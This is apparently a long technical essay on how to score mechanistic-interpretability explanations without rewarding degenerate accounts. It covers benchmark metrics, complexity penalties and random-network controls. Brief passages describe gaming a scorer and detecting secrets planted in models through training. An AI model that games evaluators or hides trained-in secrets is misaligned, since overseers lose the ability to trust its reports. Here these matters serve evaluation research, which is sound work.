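*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods for finding circuits by having each method produce circuits of many sizes, instead of choosing one size. The tasks include identifying indirect objects, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions, and the models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

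For each circuit, the scorer gives everything outside it the activations from a second prompt, usually one with a different answer. If *m* is the logit difference, *N* the whole network and ∅ the empty circuit, then

faithfulness *f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) ÷ (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)).

An empty circuit scores 0 and the whole network scores 1 by definition. (This *f* is a ratio of logit differences and is closer to fidelity than to mechanistic faithfulness.) The benchmark then summarises how *f* changes with *k*, the share of the network's edges in the circuit:

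CPR = area under *f*(*k*) from *k* = 0 to 1

CMD = area under |1 − *f*(*k*)| from *k* = 0 to 1

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) should be high, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) should be 0. In practice, the scorer measures *f* at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 percent of the edges, and joins the points with straight lines.

A submitter supplies circuits for the nine smaller sizes, the largest of which has half of the edges. The tenth is the whole network, which is included automatically in every submission. With nine empty circuits, *f* would be 0 up to *k* = 0.5 and then rise in a straight line to 1 at *k* = 1, giving a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. Random circuits do only slightly better, with CPR between 0.25 and 0.32 and CMD between 0.68 and 0.75. The benchmark thus limits the value of a whole-model account without a λ, and these figures give a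 baseline for other submissions.

### Circuits that outperform the model

A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. Many published scores are much higher. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report these results from a public competition, for indirect objects in GPT-2 Small:

| Method | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
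| Gradient-based estimates of each edge's effect (EAP-IG-inputs) | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| Average of four methods (Hybrid-Ens) | 2.43 | 0.03 |
| Dropping edges with unstable effects (ILP + PNR + Bootstrapping) | 1.89 | 0.02 |
| Scoring whole paths (IPE) | 2.24 | 0.02 |

A CPR of 2.43 means the circuits' margin in favor of the right name is, on average across sizes, more than twice the model's. This is possible because a circuit can leave out heads that reduce that margin.

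The scores in the two columns can't come from the same circuits. The area under |1 − *f*| is at least as large as the area under *f* − 1, so a set of circuits with a CPR of 2.43 must have a CMD of at least 1.43, much worse than random. Mueller and colleagues explain that one method can do well on both because they built circuits from the edges with the highest scores for CPR, but from the edges with the largest effects in either direction for CMD.

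They consider both measures valid, CPR for finding the components that help with a task and CMD for explaining the model's full algorithm, including its unhelpful components. Scoring explanations requires CMD. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) objects that CMD penalizes methods for correctly finding components with negative effects, because including these components lowers *f*. The objection is fair for small circuits, which may include harmful components before the helpful ones they counteract. But ignoring CMD would reward explanations that describe a better model than the one being studied.

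The gap has widened since. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of components with a different random budget at every step and no penalty for size. The usual penalties took about 50 times as much computation to cover the benchmark's range of sizes. The method leads the official CPR leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the next entry. By the same arithmetic, an average CPR of 5.6 means an average CMD of at least 4.6. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single untuned run of its own method beat the leader's published circuits on CMD.

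Arora and colleagues themselves point out that CPR rewards overshooting and that large circuits dominate it. Half of the area under the curve comes from circuits with more than half of the edges, and less than 1 percent comes from circuits with under 1 percent of the edges. Suppose one method needs at least 1 percent of the edges to match the model, and another needs at least 5 percent. The first gains about 0.03 over the second. But if the second overshoots by 10 percent with half of the edges, it gains 0.04 and scores higher overall.

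They propose a measure called compactness, which replaces the logit difference with the share of prompts on which the circuit still prefers the right answer. This can't exceed 1. They also measure size on a logarithmic scale:

compactness = area under that share, plotted against log *k* ÷ (log of the largest size − log of the smallest).

On the benchmark's ten sizes, circuits with under 1 percent of the edges would then contribute a third of the total, and those with more than half of the edges would contribute a tenth. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use a logarithmic scale for the same reason. The drawback is that the total depends heavily on the smallest size tested. If a scorer extended the range down to 0.01 percent, circuits below 1 percent would contribute half of the total.

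Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measure what happens when they remove the circuit. "Kill" is the drop in performance, as a share of the drop from removing every candidate component, and

net = kill on the task (at most 1) − average kill on other tasks (each at least 0).

A whole-model account scores 0 on this measure, because removing the whole model destroys performance on the other tasks as thoroughly as on the one in question. The measure therefore excludes that account without needing a penalty for size. However, it would also penalise a true account of a mechanism that many tasks share.

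### What counts as one unit of size

All these rules depend on the scorer measuring size fairly, but a submitter who chooses the unit can make almost any account look small. For example, the largest-of-four network has only three edges when drawn as a graph of components: from the embeddings to the attention head, from the head to the output, and directly from the embeddings to the output. A submitter could therefore make the whole network sound like a discovery by calling it "a circuit with three edges".

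A single edge can also carry many features. The edge from the head to the output consists of 32 numbers, which must encode how much attention each of 64 possible tokens received. Nodes also vary widely in size. In GPT-2 Small, an attention head has about 197,000 weights and a multi-layer perceptron has about 4.7 million. If complexity is measured by counting nodes, a submitter can therefore include 24 times as many weights by naming a perceptron instead of a head, with no increase in measured complexity.

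Honest researchers also have to choose what to count. The indirect-object circuit contains 18 percent of GPT-2 Small's heads, but Wang and colleagues describe it as 1.1 percent because they count each head separately at each position in the sentence and include it only at the positions where it is needed. Edge counts usually ignore position. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that standard methods include or exclude an edge at all positions together, so they can't detect whether two circuits use the same edge at different positions.

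The 1.1 percent also leaves out some of what the circuit uses. Wang and colleagues kept the multilayer perceptrons running when they tested the circuit but didn't count them. Removing any one perceptron layer after the first had little effect on performance, but removing all the layers after the first left the model unable to do the task. A scorer should count every part it leaves running towards an account's complexity, whether or not that part appears in the account.

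MIB responds to differences in grain with a weighted edge count:

size = sum, over the edges in the circuit, of (dimensions included ÷ all dimensions of the component that the edge leaves).

If an account uses 8 of the 32 dimensions of a head's output, each edge leaving that head counts as a quarter of an edge. Including a whole node counts as including all the edges that leave it. This stops a submitter from making an account look small by listing a whole layer as one component, as Redwood's penalty per dimension does in causal scrubbing. But accounts made of nodes do badly on the benchmark because each node counts as so many edges, and one component alone could exceed the smallest size limits.

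The number of dimensions can still differ from the number of features. If the network spreads one feature across all 32 numbers, the complexity score counts the full edge. The submitter could rotate the axes so that the feature takes up one dimension, but a rotation of 32 dimensions has 496 free parameters, and the scorer would have to count those too. Weighting by parameters has a similar weakness, because a large matrix may do something simple. I expect any single unit to favour some true accounts over others, so a scorer should at least check whether its ranking holds under a different unit.

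### When nobody knows the mechanism's size

Setting a fixed budget requires guessing how large the true mechanism is. Many researchers set it as a percentage of the model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that circuits often contain less than 5 percent of a model's edges, and *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives its main results at 5 percent before showing other sizes. A fixed percentage makes methods easy to compare, but it allows longer explanations for larger models, even though people are no more willing to read them. Arora and colleagues stopped a version of Llama 3.1 from refusing requests by restoring 1 percent of its weights to their values before fine-tuning. The result is precise about location, but it still involves 80 million of the model's 8 billion weights.

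Degenerate accounts give an upper limit for the budget. For the largest-of-four network, the budget should be well below the 30,000 bits that a table of 1,000 test answers takes. The size of the rule would suggest a lower limit, but in a real case nobody knows the rule yet. A scorer could instead use networks with known circuits to see how many bits a correct account needs. Mueller and colleagues trained one such network, a small transformer containing a chosen indirect-object circuit, so they could check whether methods ranked the circuit's true edges above the others. However, circuits that researchers build in may be tidier than those that ordinary training produces.

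The shape of the curve is also informative. Between the small and middle accounts in the earlier example, each extra unit of size removes about 0.003 of error. Between the middle and large accounts, each unit removes 0.018. Scoring with a budget of 45 would select the middle account without showing that five more units would have removed nearly all the errors. A sudden drop in error like this suggests that the account now includes the last necessary part of a mechanism. A lookup table's curve has no such drop, because on fresh inputs each stored answer helps about as much as the one before.

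A scorer should publish the whole curve and choose the winner using a budget fixed before anyone submits. The method of removing components should also be fixed in advance, since *CircuitKIT* (2026) warns that changing this alone can reverse the ranking of methods. The scorer could also require the accounts at different sizes to be nested, so that each larger one only adds to the one before. MIB accepts either a single ranking of components, which produces nested circuits, or a separate circuit for each size. Nesting would stop a submitter from offering a rule at one size and an unrelated table at the next, but it would also exclude a good large account that doesn't contain the best small one.

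## When does a complexity penalty pick the wrong explanation?

A budget, a penalty and a curve all rank the smaller of two equally accurate accounts higher. This helps exclude copies, tables and fitted functions, but it can also rank a false account above a true one. Under a penalty, an explanation can score better by storing an answer that the network computes, or by giving a shorter method than the one the network uses. If a network has memorised something, a scorer that counts every table as degenerate will reject the correct account.

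### A stored answer that the network doesn't have

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of a penalty that causes memorisation. Olah calls the note very preliminary and asks readers to put little confidence in its claims.

The example uses a transcoder, which is a sparse replacement for one layer of a network. It predicts the layer's output from its input using a set of features. Each feature switches on for certain inputs and adds to the predicted output. Training penalises both errors and active features, so only a few features should be on for any one input.

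The layer in the example takes the absolute value of each of its inputs. A transcoder can do this with two features per input, one for positive values and one for negative:

|*x*| = max(0, *x*) + max(0, −*x*).

Olah first trained a transcoder on data in which each input was either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1, and it learned almost exactly these features. He then made about 5 percent of the data a single repeated point, *p*, which has a 1 in the first three positions and 0 everywhere else. The transcoder now learned an extra feature that adds

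*p* × max(0, *w*(*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> + *x*<sub>3</sub>) − *b*)

to the output, where *w* and *b* are learned numbers. Olah calls this a datapoint feature, because it switches on for *p* and outputs *p*. The layer has nothing like it, since it handles each input separately.

Suppose *w* is 1 and *b* is 2. At *p*, the first three inputs add up to 3, so the feature outputs exactly *p*. It switches on for other data only if those inputs add up to more than 2, which happens at most about 2 percent of the time with random inputs.

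The penalty favors the datapoint feature because that feature replaces three ordinary ones at *p*. If each active feature adds *c* to the penalty and *p* makes up a share *r* of the data, the replacement lowers the average penalty per input by 2*cr*. This reduction is zero if there is no penalty or no repetition. Olah varied the penalty and the repetition and found that their product controls whether datapoint features form. The reduction has to outweigh the damage the transcoder does by tilting its ordinary features so that they stay off at *p*.

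Fresh tests drawn from the same data wouldn't expose the stored answer, because *p* would still appear and the feature would still get it right. Counting the feature's own length in the penalty might not help either. The feature has seven numbers (three input weights, three output weights and *b*), or 224 bits at 32 bits each. If it takes 10 bits to name each active feature, the datapoint feature saves 20 bits whenever *p* appears, so 12 appearances more than offset its length. *p* would appear about 50 times in a test of 1,000 inputs.

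An unusual input could expose the wrong explanation. If the first three inputs are all 0.9, the layer outputs 0.9 for each, but the datapoint feature outputs only 0.7.

### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Olah removed the datapoint feature by also comparing the Jacobians of the layer and the transcoder. A Jacobian is a table of slopes that show how much each output changes for a small change in each input. At *p*, raising the first input by 0.01 raises only the layer's first output. If the transcoder relies on the datapoint feature, the same change raises all three of its outputs by 0.01. The transcoder's outputs at *p* match the layer's, but six of the nine slopes between these three inputs and three outputs are wrong.

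This comparison is informative because the Jacobian of a layer of this type is each active neuron's input weights multiplied by its output weights, summed over those neurons. Reordering the neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes neither the mechanism nor the Jacobian.

Olah added the squared difference between the two Jacobians to the training penalty. Computing the full Jacobians would take a lot of computation, so he multiplied each by the same random vector and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average, up to a constant. The datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the first three inputs stayed slightly tilted.

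The transcoder could still get a low penalty without being sparse, because the training penalty only approximates true sparsity. True sparsity depends on the number of active features, but gradient descent can't easily work with a count, so researchers usually penalize the size of each activation. A feature with large weights and a very negative *b* can be barely active and still have a steep slope. For example, max(0, 100*x* − 99.99) has an activation of only 0.01 at *x* = 1. With an output weight of 0.01, it changes the slope there by 1 and the output by only 0.0001. This feature adds only 0.01 to the size penalty, but it would add 1 to a count. A transcoder could use such features to correct its slopes while barely increasing the penalty.

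Olah used a version of the penalty that levels off for large activations, which brings it closer to a count of active features. He also suggests penalizing each active feature by its contribution to the Jacobian. In this example, that penalty would be 100 × 0.01 = 1.

But Olah doesn't think a transcoder should match the Jacobian perfectly. A network may spread one feature across ten neurons that also help represent other things. In that case, he expects the Jacobian to contain one strong pattern for the feature and nine weak ones that are by-products of sharing neurons. If a scorer required a perfect match, explanations would have to describe those by-products too.

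### Slopes in real language models

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared slopes in trained language models. In one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian (its matrix of slopes) had a similarity of about 0.3 to the original layer's, where 1 means that they match up to overall size. Nearly all of this similarity came from features that closely copied a single neuron. The other features alone reached only about 0.05, and were also less likely to reappear when the researchers retrained transcoders from a different random start.

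One of the researchers' results resembles Olah's example, though they weren't looking for memorised datapoints, and slopes alone don't show whether an explanation is faithful. They looked for features that detect common two-word phrases and checked whether each feature responded most strongly to its phrase. This was true for 75.6 percent of phrases with transcoder features, and for almost none with single neurons. A common phrase is a kind of repeated datapoint, so a sparsity penalty would favour a single feature for it. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents such features.

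*Sparse Transformer* (2026) compared transcoders with sparse autoencoders on a test model whose true features were known. The transcoders' output directions had an average similarity of 0.709 to the true ones, compared with 0.465 for sparse autoencoders, which only reconstruct a layer's activations. Training transcoders to imitate a calculation seems to rule out some convenient but false features, though evidently not all of them.

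### Two ways to sort a list

An explanation may describe the wrong method even if it stores nothing. Bubble sort goes through a list, swaps any neighbours that are in the wrong order, and repeats this until a pass makes no swaps. Merge sort sorts each half of the list separately, then combines the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of their two front items. Both give the same output for every input, and bubble sort usually takes less code. If a network used merge sort, a scorer that compared only outputs and penalized length would give bubble sort the better score.

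The penalty would give an even better score to "output the sorted list", which describes no method. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows how to reduce a full account of bubble sort to this one. The full account has variables for the result of each comparison, the item the algorithm is carrying along, and the list after each pass. Dropping and merging these variables eventually leaves a one-node account like those that pass causal scrubbing.

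If the account is detailed enough, some interventions distinguish the two algorithms. Given the list 4, 3, 1, 2, both algorithms start by comparing 4 with 3.

| Change | Bubble sort outputs | Merge sort outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Replace the whole list with 8, 6, 5, 7 before sorting | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| Change the result of the first comparison to "in order" | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |

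Replacing the whole list gives both algorithms a new input, which they sort correctly. If the result of the first comparison, between 4 and 3, is changed instead, the error persists in merge sort because it never compares those numbers again, but bubble sort corrects it on a later pass. A scorer could therefore tell the two algorithms apart by copying in the result of that comparison from a run on 1, 2, 3, 4.

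The penalty may still pick the wrong explanation if the scorer makes too few such interventions. Suppose the bubble-sort account is 60 bits shorter. Four different items have 24 possible orders, so correcting one wrong prediction takes about 5 bits, and about a dozen wrong predictions cancel the 60-bit advantage. If only one intervention in a hundred distinguishes the algorithms, the scorer needs about 1,200 interventions.

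Olah points out that if two sorting algorithms had to have the same memory contents after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. Transcoders are similarly constrained, because each one replaces a single layer and has to match that layer's output. A complexity penalty is more likely to pick the wrong explanation when the explanation covers many layers and has to match only the final answer.

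Networks may well use methods that aren't the simplest. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, a family of language models from Meta, uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts such as the months of the year. The simplest way to find the month five months after October is to move five places round a circle of twelve. Someone using base-10 addition would instead work out 10 + 5 = 15 and then convert 15 to March. The two methods always give the same month, but only base-10 addition involves a tens digit. If a network stored the tens digit of 15 separately, changing that digit to 0 should change the answer to May.

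*Evaluating Explanations* cites two research groups that analysed the same algorithmic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms for the same model. If one account is shorter, that is some reason to test it first, but it doesn't show which mechanism the model uses.

### When the network really is a table

Some behaviour follows no rule. A network that names the capitals of 195 countries can't work out "Paris" from "France". Listing the capitals takes about 1,480 bits if each is a choice among 195 names, and the list can't be shortened much. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also accept that models may have memorised some answers, and that models trained on randomised data may memorise without ever generalising.

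A scorer that bans tables would reject a correct account of such a network. A scorer that allows them can still require more than a list of outputs. A mechanistic account should identify where the network recognises the country and where it retrieves the capital. The scorer can then replace the network's representation of France with that of Italy and check that the answer changes to "Rome", a result that a list of outputs alone would not predict.

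ARC would accept a lookup table if no other explanation has a lower total under surprise accounting. Olah considers datapoint features fine if they reflect the underlying model. The two tests usually agree, but they can differ because ARC's is whether a better explanation exists and Olah's is whether the network stores the answers.

A complexity penalty can pick the wrong explanation when there are very few possible inputs. A network that computes XOR on two bits has only four answers, so listing them takes 4 bits. Any useful description of its mechanism will probably take more, so the table passes ARC's test even if the network computes each answer and stores none. This problem shrinks as the number of inputs grows. If a network computes whether an odd number of its ten input bits are 1, the table takes 1,024 bits, so the penalty favors a 50-bit description of the mechanism.

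The opposite disagreement seems possible when a network has memorised answers that follow a simple rule. Suppose it stores the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 as 144 separate facts. Listing the products takes 1,152 bits at 8 bits each, far more than writing "it multiplies". If the penalty counts only the bits needed to describe the outputs, it favours the rule, even though the network uses the table. Surprise accounting should do better, because the weights contain no multiplication procedure. But without an agreed way to count bits for a real network, ARC's test may not give a clear result. A scorer could distinguish the two explanations by testing the network on 13 × 7, because the rule predicts 91 and the stored table has no entry for it.

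When the two tests disagree about a mechanism, Olah's is the better guide, because ARC's can accept a table that the network doesn't contain. But Olah's is harder to apply, because he knew what his layer computed, and researchers usually don't know this about a trained network. Looking at the network's slopes might help. If the network stores the answer for *p*, its Jacobian near *p* should show this, and matching the Jacobian should preserve the datapoint feature.

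### How much error is acceptable?

An explanation shorter than the network will usually get something wrong, so a scorer has to decide how much error to allow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this depends on what the reader wants to do. Guarantees about a critical system may need a very precise explanation, while a rougher one may be enough to monitor or steer a model. A maximally precise explanation would also have to include a lot of noise. They quote a saying, "Dmitry's Koan", that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision. An extended version adds that they have to choose a metric for precision too.

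The choice of metric can reverse a ranking. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only a layer's most active neurons and applies a trained linear correction. The transcoders came closer to the layer's own output, but the simpler replacement came closer to the original model's predictions for the next word.

*Evaluating Explanations* sets out a longer list of virtues, drawn from the philosophy of science, and places accuracy and simplicity on a trade-off curve. It counts a full record of the network's calculation on an input as a valid explanation, because the record is accurate, causal and testable, but not as a good one, because it compresses nothing and treats every input separately. The framework gives most weight to simplicity, to "fruitfulness" (success on data that wasn't available when the explanation was written), and to being hard to vary.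 It also favours explanations that use the same parts to account for many observations.

A datapoint feature should score poorly on fruitfulness unless the new data repeats the same point. Ruling out a full copy of the network still requires a simplicity criterion. The framework distinguishes three measures of simplicity: the number of things an explanation mentions, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently, and the framework leaves open which is right. The choice has practical effects. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that sparse autoencoders stopped splitting features unnecessarily when researchers judged them by description length instead of by the number of active features.

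### Ninety percent of what?

Researchers often report fidelity as the share of loss recovered. Redwood's causal scrubbing formula measures this relative to a baseline of shuffled outputs, but a scorer can use a different baseline.

If a language model has a loss of 3.0 and its explanation has a loss of 3.8, the explanation on average gives the right token less than half the probability that the model does. The share of the loss that the explanation recovers depends heavily on the baseline. All the losses below are invented except the one for giving every token equal probability, which follows from the size of GPT-2's vocabulary.

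| Baseline | Baseline loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs, paired with the wrong texts | 14.0 | 93 percent |
| Guessing evenly among 50,257 tokens | 10.8 | 90 percent |
| How common each token is | 7.0 | 80 percent |
| How common each token is after the previous one | 5.0 | 60 percent |
| A much smaller trained model | 4.0 | 20 percent |

The explanation is the same in every row. Much of a 90 percent figure may come from simple word frequencies, so the figure can overstate how much of what the model has learned the explanation captures.

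When a scorer subtracts a penalty for size, changing the baseline can change which of two explanations of the same model wins, even though it doesn't change which one recovers more loss. Reducing the loss by 0.1 adds about 1.3 percentage points with even guessing as the baseline, and 10 points with the smaller model. If the penalty per bit stays the same, a weak baseline gives accuracy less weight and favours shorter, less accurate explanations. A scorer should therefore report the raw losses and include a simple competitor that already captures the easy part of the behaviour.

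### Do large networks have short explanations?

Some critics doubt that an acceptable trade-off exists for large models. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, note that the weights of advanced models take up terabytes, while a person can work with perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. A usable explanation would therefore have to compress the model by a factor of about a billion. They argue that if such compression were possible, the model itself could probably be far simpler.

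The largest-of-four network fits this argument: it has a very short explanation, and a one-line program can replace it. Nobody can write a short program that does what a large language model does. But researchers rarely try to explain a whole model at once, and some individual behaviours may depend on small parts of it. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite work that traced addition in an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama to 28 neurons in one layer. When they removed the contributions of the matching transcoder features, accuracy at addition fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. This suggests that a full account of how the model adds may be much shorter than the model, though these results don't provide one.

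Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on explanations that are completely faithful, meaning that a program can compute the AI's output probabilities from them to any precision. Apart from a constant and a small logarithmic term,

bits of surprise at the right answer + bits of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right answer.

Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the right answer when given the question as input. The proof builds such a program from the explanation, which supplies the AI's probabilities, and a code based on those probabilities, which picks out the answer. This program can't be shorter than the shortest possible one, so if the task is complex and the AI is good at it, the explanation has to be long.

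An answer's complexity can't be much greater than its length, because a program can contain the whole answer. So if a model's replies are a few paragraphs long, the theorem can't rule out an explanation of about that length. It also doesn't cover partial explanations, which Suzuki and Wang leave to future work. They recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for a given use.

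The weaker version of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call Explanatory Optimism holds that people can understand most of the important behaviour of neural networks. They consider this necessary for mechanistic interpretability to succeed, but they present it as a conjecture and don't argue that it is true.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other objection is that compression loses edge cases, where safety risks often arise. A complexity penalty makes this worse. Suppose a network does something dangerous on one input in a million, and describing this takes 100 bits. If each unexplained occurrence adds 16 bits to the total, including the description lowers the total only after seven occurrences, or about seven million random tests. On a test of 1,000 inputs, an account that leaves out the dangerous behavior would almost always score better.

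*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also warns that a minimal explanation may omit variables that matter on rare inputs, and recommends adding stress tests on groups of prompts designed to bring out alternative mechanisms. If a tenth of the tests triggered the dangerous behaviour, the 100-bit description would save as many bits as it adds after about 70 tests. But the scorer would need some idea of which prompts might trigger that behaviour.

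## How can a scorer be tested before anyone relies on it?

Every defence against degenerate explanations lets some through, and a few defences also reject true accounts. Before anyone uses a scorer, its designers can find out which mistakes it makes by writing bad explanations themselves and seeing how they score.

### Submitting degenerate accounts on purpose

The simplest experiment needs one network that people already understand. The designers submit the account they believe is correct, together with the worst accounts they can think of, and require the correct one to win. For the largest-of-four network, the entries could be:

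- the rule "attend to the largest token and copy it", with a note of which weights do the attending and which do the copying;
- the whole network, once as a call and once as 8,320 pasted numbers;
- a table of every test that submitters can see, with 63 as its default answer;
- the constant answer 63;
- a flexible function fitted to the network's outputs;
- the knockout tournament, with an alignment map fitted to make it pass.

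A scorer that measures only agreement fails when tested with a copy of the model, and so does causal scrubbing if a submitter may declare that everything matters. Whether a two-part code over all 16.8 million inputs passes depends on the precision of the weights, and its designers could easily overlook this until they saw a copy get the best score.

A scorer should be tested on strong versions of each kind of bad entry. Sutter and colleagues needed thousands of steps to fit a map to a random language model, so a designer who stopped fitting early would have overrated the scorer. Fitted entries should get at least as much data and computation as a determined submitter would use.

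An AI agent could also look for tricks that a scorer's designers haven't thought of. Zhong and colleagues had a coding agent improve a method for predicting models' decisions, and it tried 78 versions in about 25 hours, at a cost of $600 in fees. A scorer's designers could ask a similar agent to get a high score with explanations from which a reader learns nothing, then read the explanations that score highest.

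| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, secret inputs | Tables of the visible tests | Copies; fitted functions that generalise |
| Secret interventions | Detailed accounts with the right outputs and the wrong steps | Copies; one-node accounts; very flexible alignment maps |
| Comparing answers one by one | False accounts whose errors cancel on average | Copies; one-node accounts |
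| A charge for length that includes the network's weights | Copies, large tables and most fitted functions | Short training scripts; false accounts shorter than the true one |
| A charge for computation | Copies, training scripts and complete tables | Random sampling, if the scorer accepts estimates |
| Linear alignment maps only | Maps that work out the answer themselves | Some false accounts |
| Rerunning the method on random networks | Methods that can explain anything | False accounts that fit only the trained network |

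Adding a defence helps only if it catches degenerate explanations that the others miss. A copy of the model passes the defences in the first three rows, so a team that already has all three should next add a penalty for weights or computation.

### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for chance matches.

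*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers ran it on 300 sentences from film reviews and averaged each layer's activations over each sentence. They then checked whether the main directions in which these averages varied correlated with the review being positive or negative. Some did, at the usual threshold of *p* < 0.05. About one in twenty would pass by chance, and the researchers deliberately didn't correct for this. They don't expect the correlations to remain significant after correction.

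A correction wouldn't remove their other finding, that a probe trained on the same random activations also predicted the sentiment to some extent. Random layers can preserve a lot of information about which words a sentence contains, and a probe can learn from that.

The researchers propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which somebody has inferred from limited data and should test against a stated alternative. If the alternative is that the method would do as well on a random network, the test goes like this:

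1. Run the method on the trained network and record its score, *T*.
2. Give the network random weights, run the whole method again, and record the new score. Do this *B* times.
3. Compute *p* = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least *T*) ÷ (*B* + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Twenty are enough to get below 0.05.

The researchers repeated the sentiment experiment with 1,000 sentences and 100 random versions of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model easily beat guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only those on the trained model's middle layers did significantly better than probes on the random versions.

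In a third experiment, probes on Pythia-160M predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the later layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in location, and the random layers reduced this to about 38 percent. The trained layers ended up clearly better than the random ones but only slightly better than the embeddings. Most of what the probe read was therefore already in the embeddings.

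Feature dictionaries need the same control. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites a finding that automated scores for the labels of sparse-autoencoder features can be similar for random and trained transformers. Sutter and colleagues found that fitted alignment maps can score perfectly on both kinds of model.

The control works well against whole-model accounts. A method that always submits a copy scores 1 on the trained network and 1 on every random one, so *p* = 1. The same is true of complete tables and of any function flexible enough to fit every network perfectly. But the designers must rerun the explanation method on each random network. If they only test the finished explanation on those networks, the 8,320 pasted weights will match the trained network perfectly and the random ones badly, so the copy will look like a discovery specific to the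 trained network.

The control doesn't rule out the tournament, because random networks don't output the largest token, so the tournament fits the trained network far better than it fits them. A random network can also be easy to explain, for instance if it gives nearly the same output for every input. In that case, a high score on the random network doesn't show that the method is bad.

Randomising a single layer tests whether a result depends on what that layer learned, and testing partly trained networks shows when in training the result appeared. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* compares a labelled group of features with random groups that have the same number of features in each layer, so the groups differ only in how well they match the concept. A circuit can likewise be compared with a random circuit that has the same number of components in each layer.

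*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes a control that uses a network trained on shuffled labels. A good explanation method should explain this network differently from one trained on the correct labels. The control could be especially useful for testing a scorer that penalises length, because a lookup table is roughly the right account of the network trained on shuffled labels.

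### Networks with a known mechanism

All of these tests are more informative if the designers know the right explanation, which they can ensure by building the network themselves. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes about the smallest possible example. The input *X* is 0 or 1, two nodes *A* and *B* each copy it, and the output is "*A* or *B*".

Suppose a mechanism consists of two nodes, *A* and *B*, and a scorer tests a circuit by setting every node outside it to 0. If {*A*}, {*B*} and {*A*, *B*} all reproduce the output perfectly, a size penalty favors {*A*} and {*B*} over {*A*, *B*}, even though each of the smaller circuits omits half of the mechanism. No simplicity rule that treats the two nodes alike can choose between {*A*} and {*B*}.

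More interventions solve the problem here. If the scorer sets *A* to 1 while *X* is 0, the network outputs 1. Under the account {*B*}, *A* doesn't matter and the output should be 0, so that account fails. {*A*} fails in the same way when the scorer changes *B*, which leaves only the full circuit. The researchers could choose the right interventions because they had built the network. They consider it an open problem to find them in a large network, where backup routes may work only in some contexts.

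Tracr and InterpBench provide larger networks of this kind. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the program is a correct account of the network by construction. InterpBench is a collection of small transformers trained to carry out chosen algorithms in chosen components. Because their weights come from training, they should look more like those of ordinary networks than Tracr's do.

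With such tools, designers could make two networks that produce the same outputs differently. One would attend to the largest token and copy it, and the other would compare tokens in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. A good scorer should prefer the tournament account for the second network, whereas a two-part code that covers only outputs would favor the same account for both. Sutter and colleagues ran this kind of test with their two logical formulas and found that linear maps could distinguish the formulas when RevNets could not. The artificial graphs in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* served the same purpose.

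If a scorer fails on a built network, that is strong evidence against it, and it counts for more than a pass would because built mechanisms may be tidier than learned ones.

Karvonen and colleagues tested three kinds of interpretability tool that had helped agents discover habits or secrets that researchers had planted in a model through training. None of them helped with behaviour that the researchers hadn't planted. The likely reason is that narrow training leaves obvious traces. If a model has been trained to hide a word, for example, an agent can look at which concepts are active as the model begins its reply and pick out one that appears nowhere in the conversation. Natural behaviour usually depends on something already in the prompt, so no concept stands out. If designers adjust a scorer only on planted mechanisms, it might likewise give methods credit for detecting traces of the planting.

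### Damaging a correct explanation

Designers can also take a correct explanation, make it worse in a known way, and check that its score falls. The best evidence on this test comes from a simpler kind of explanation, the plain-language label for a single neuron. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets and is shown six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

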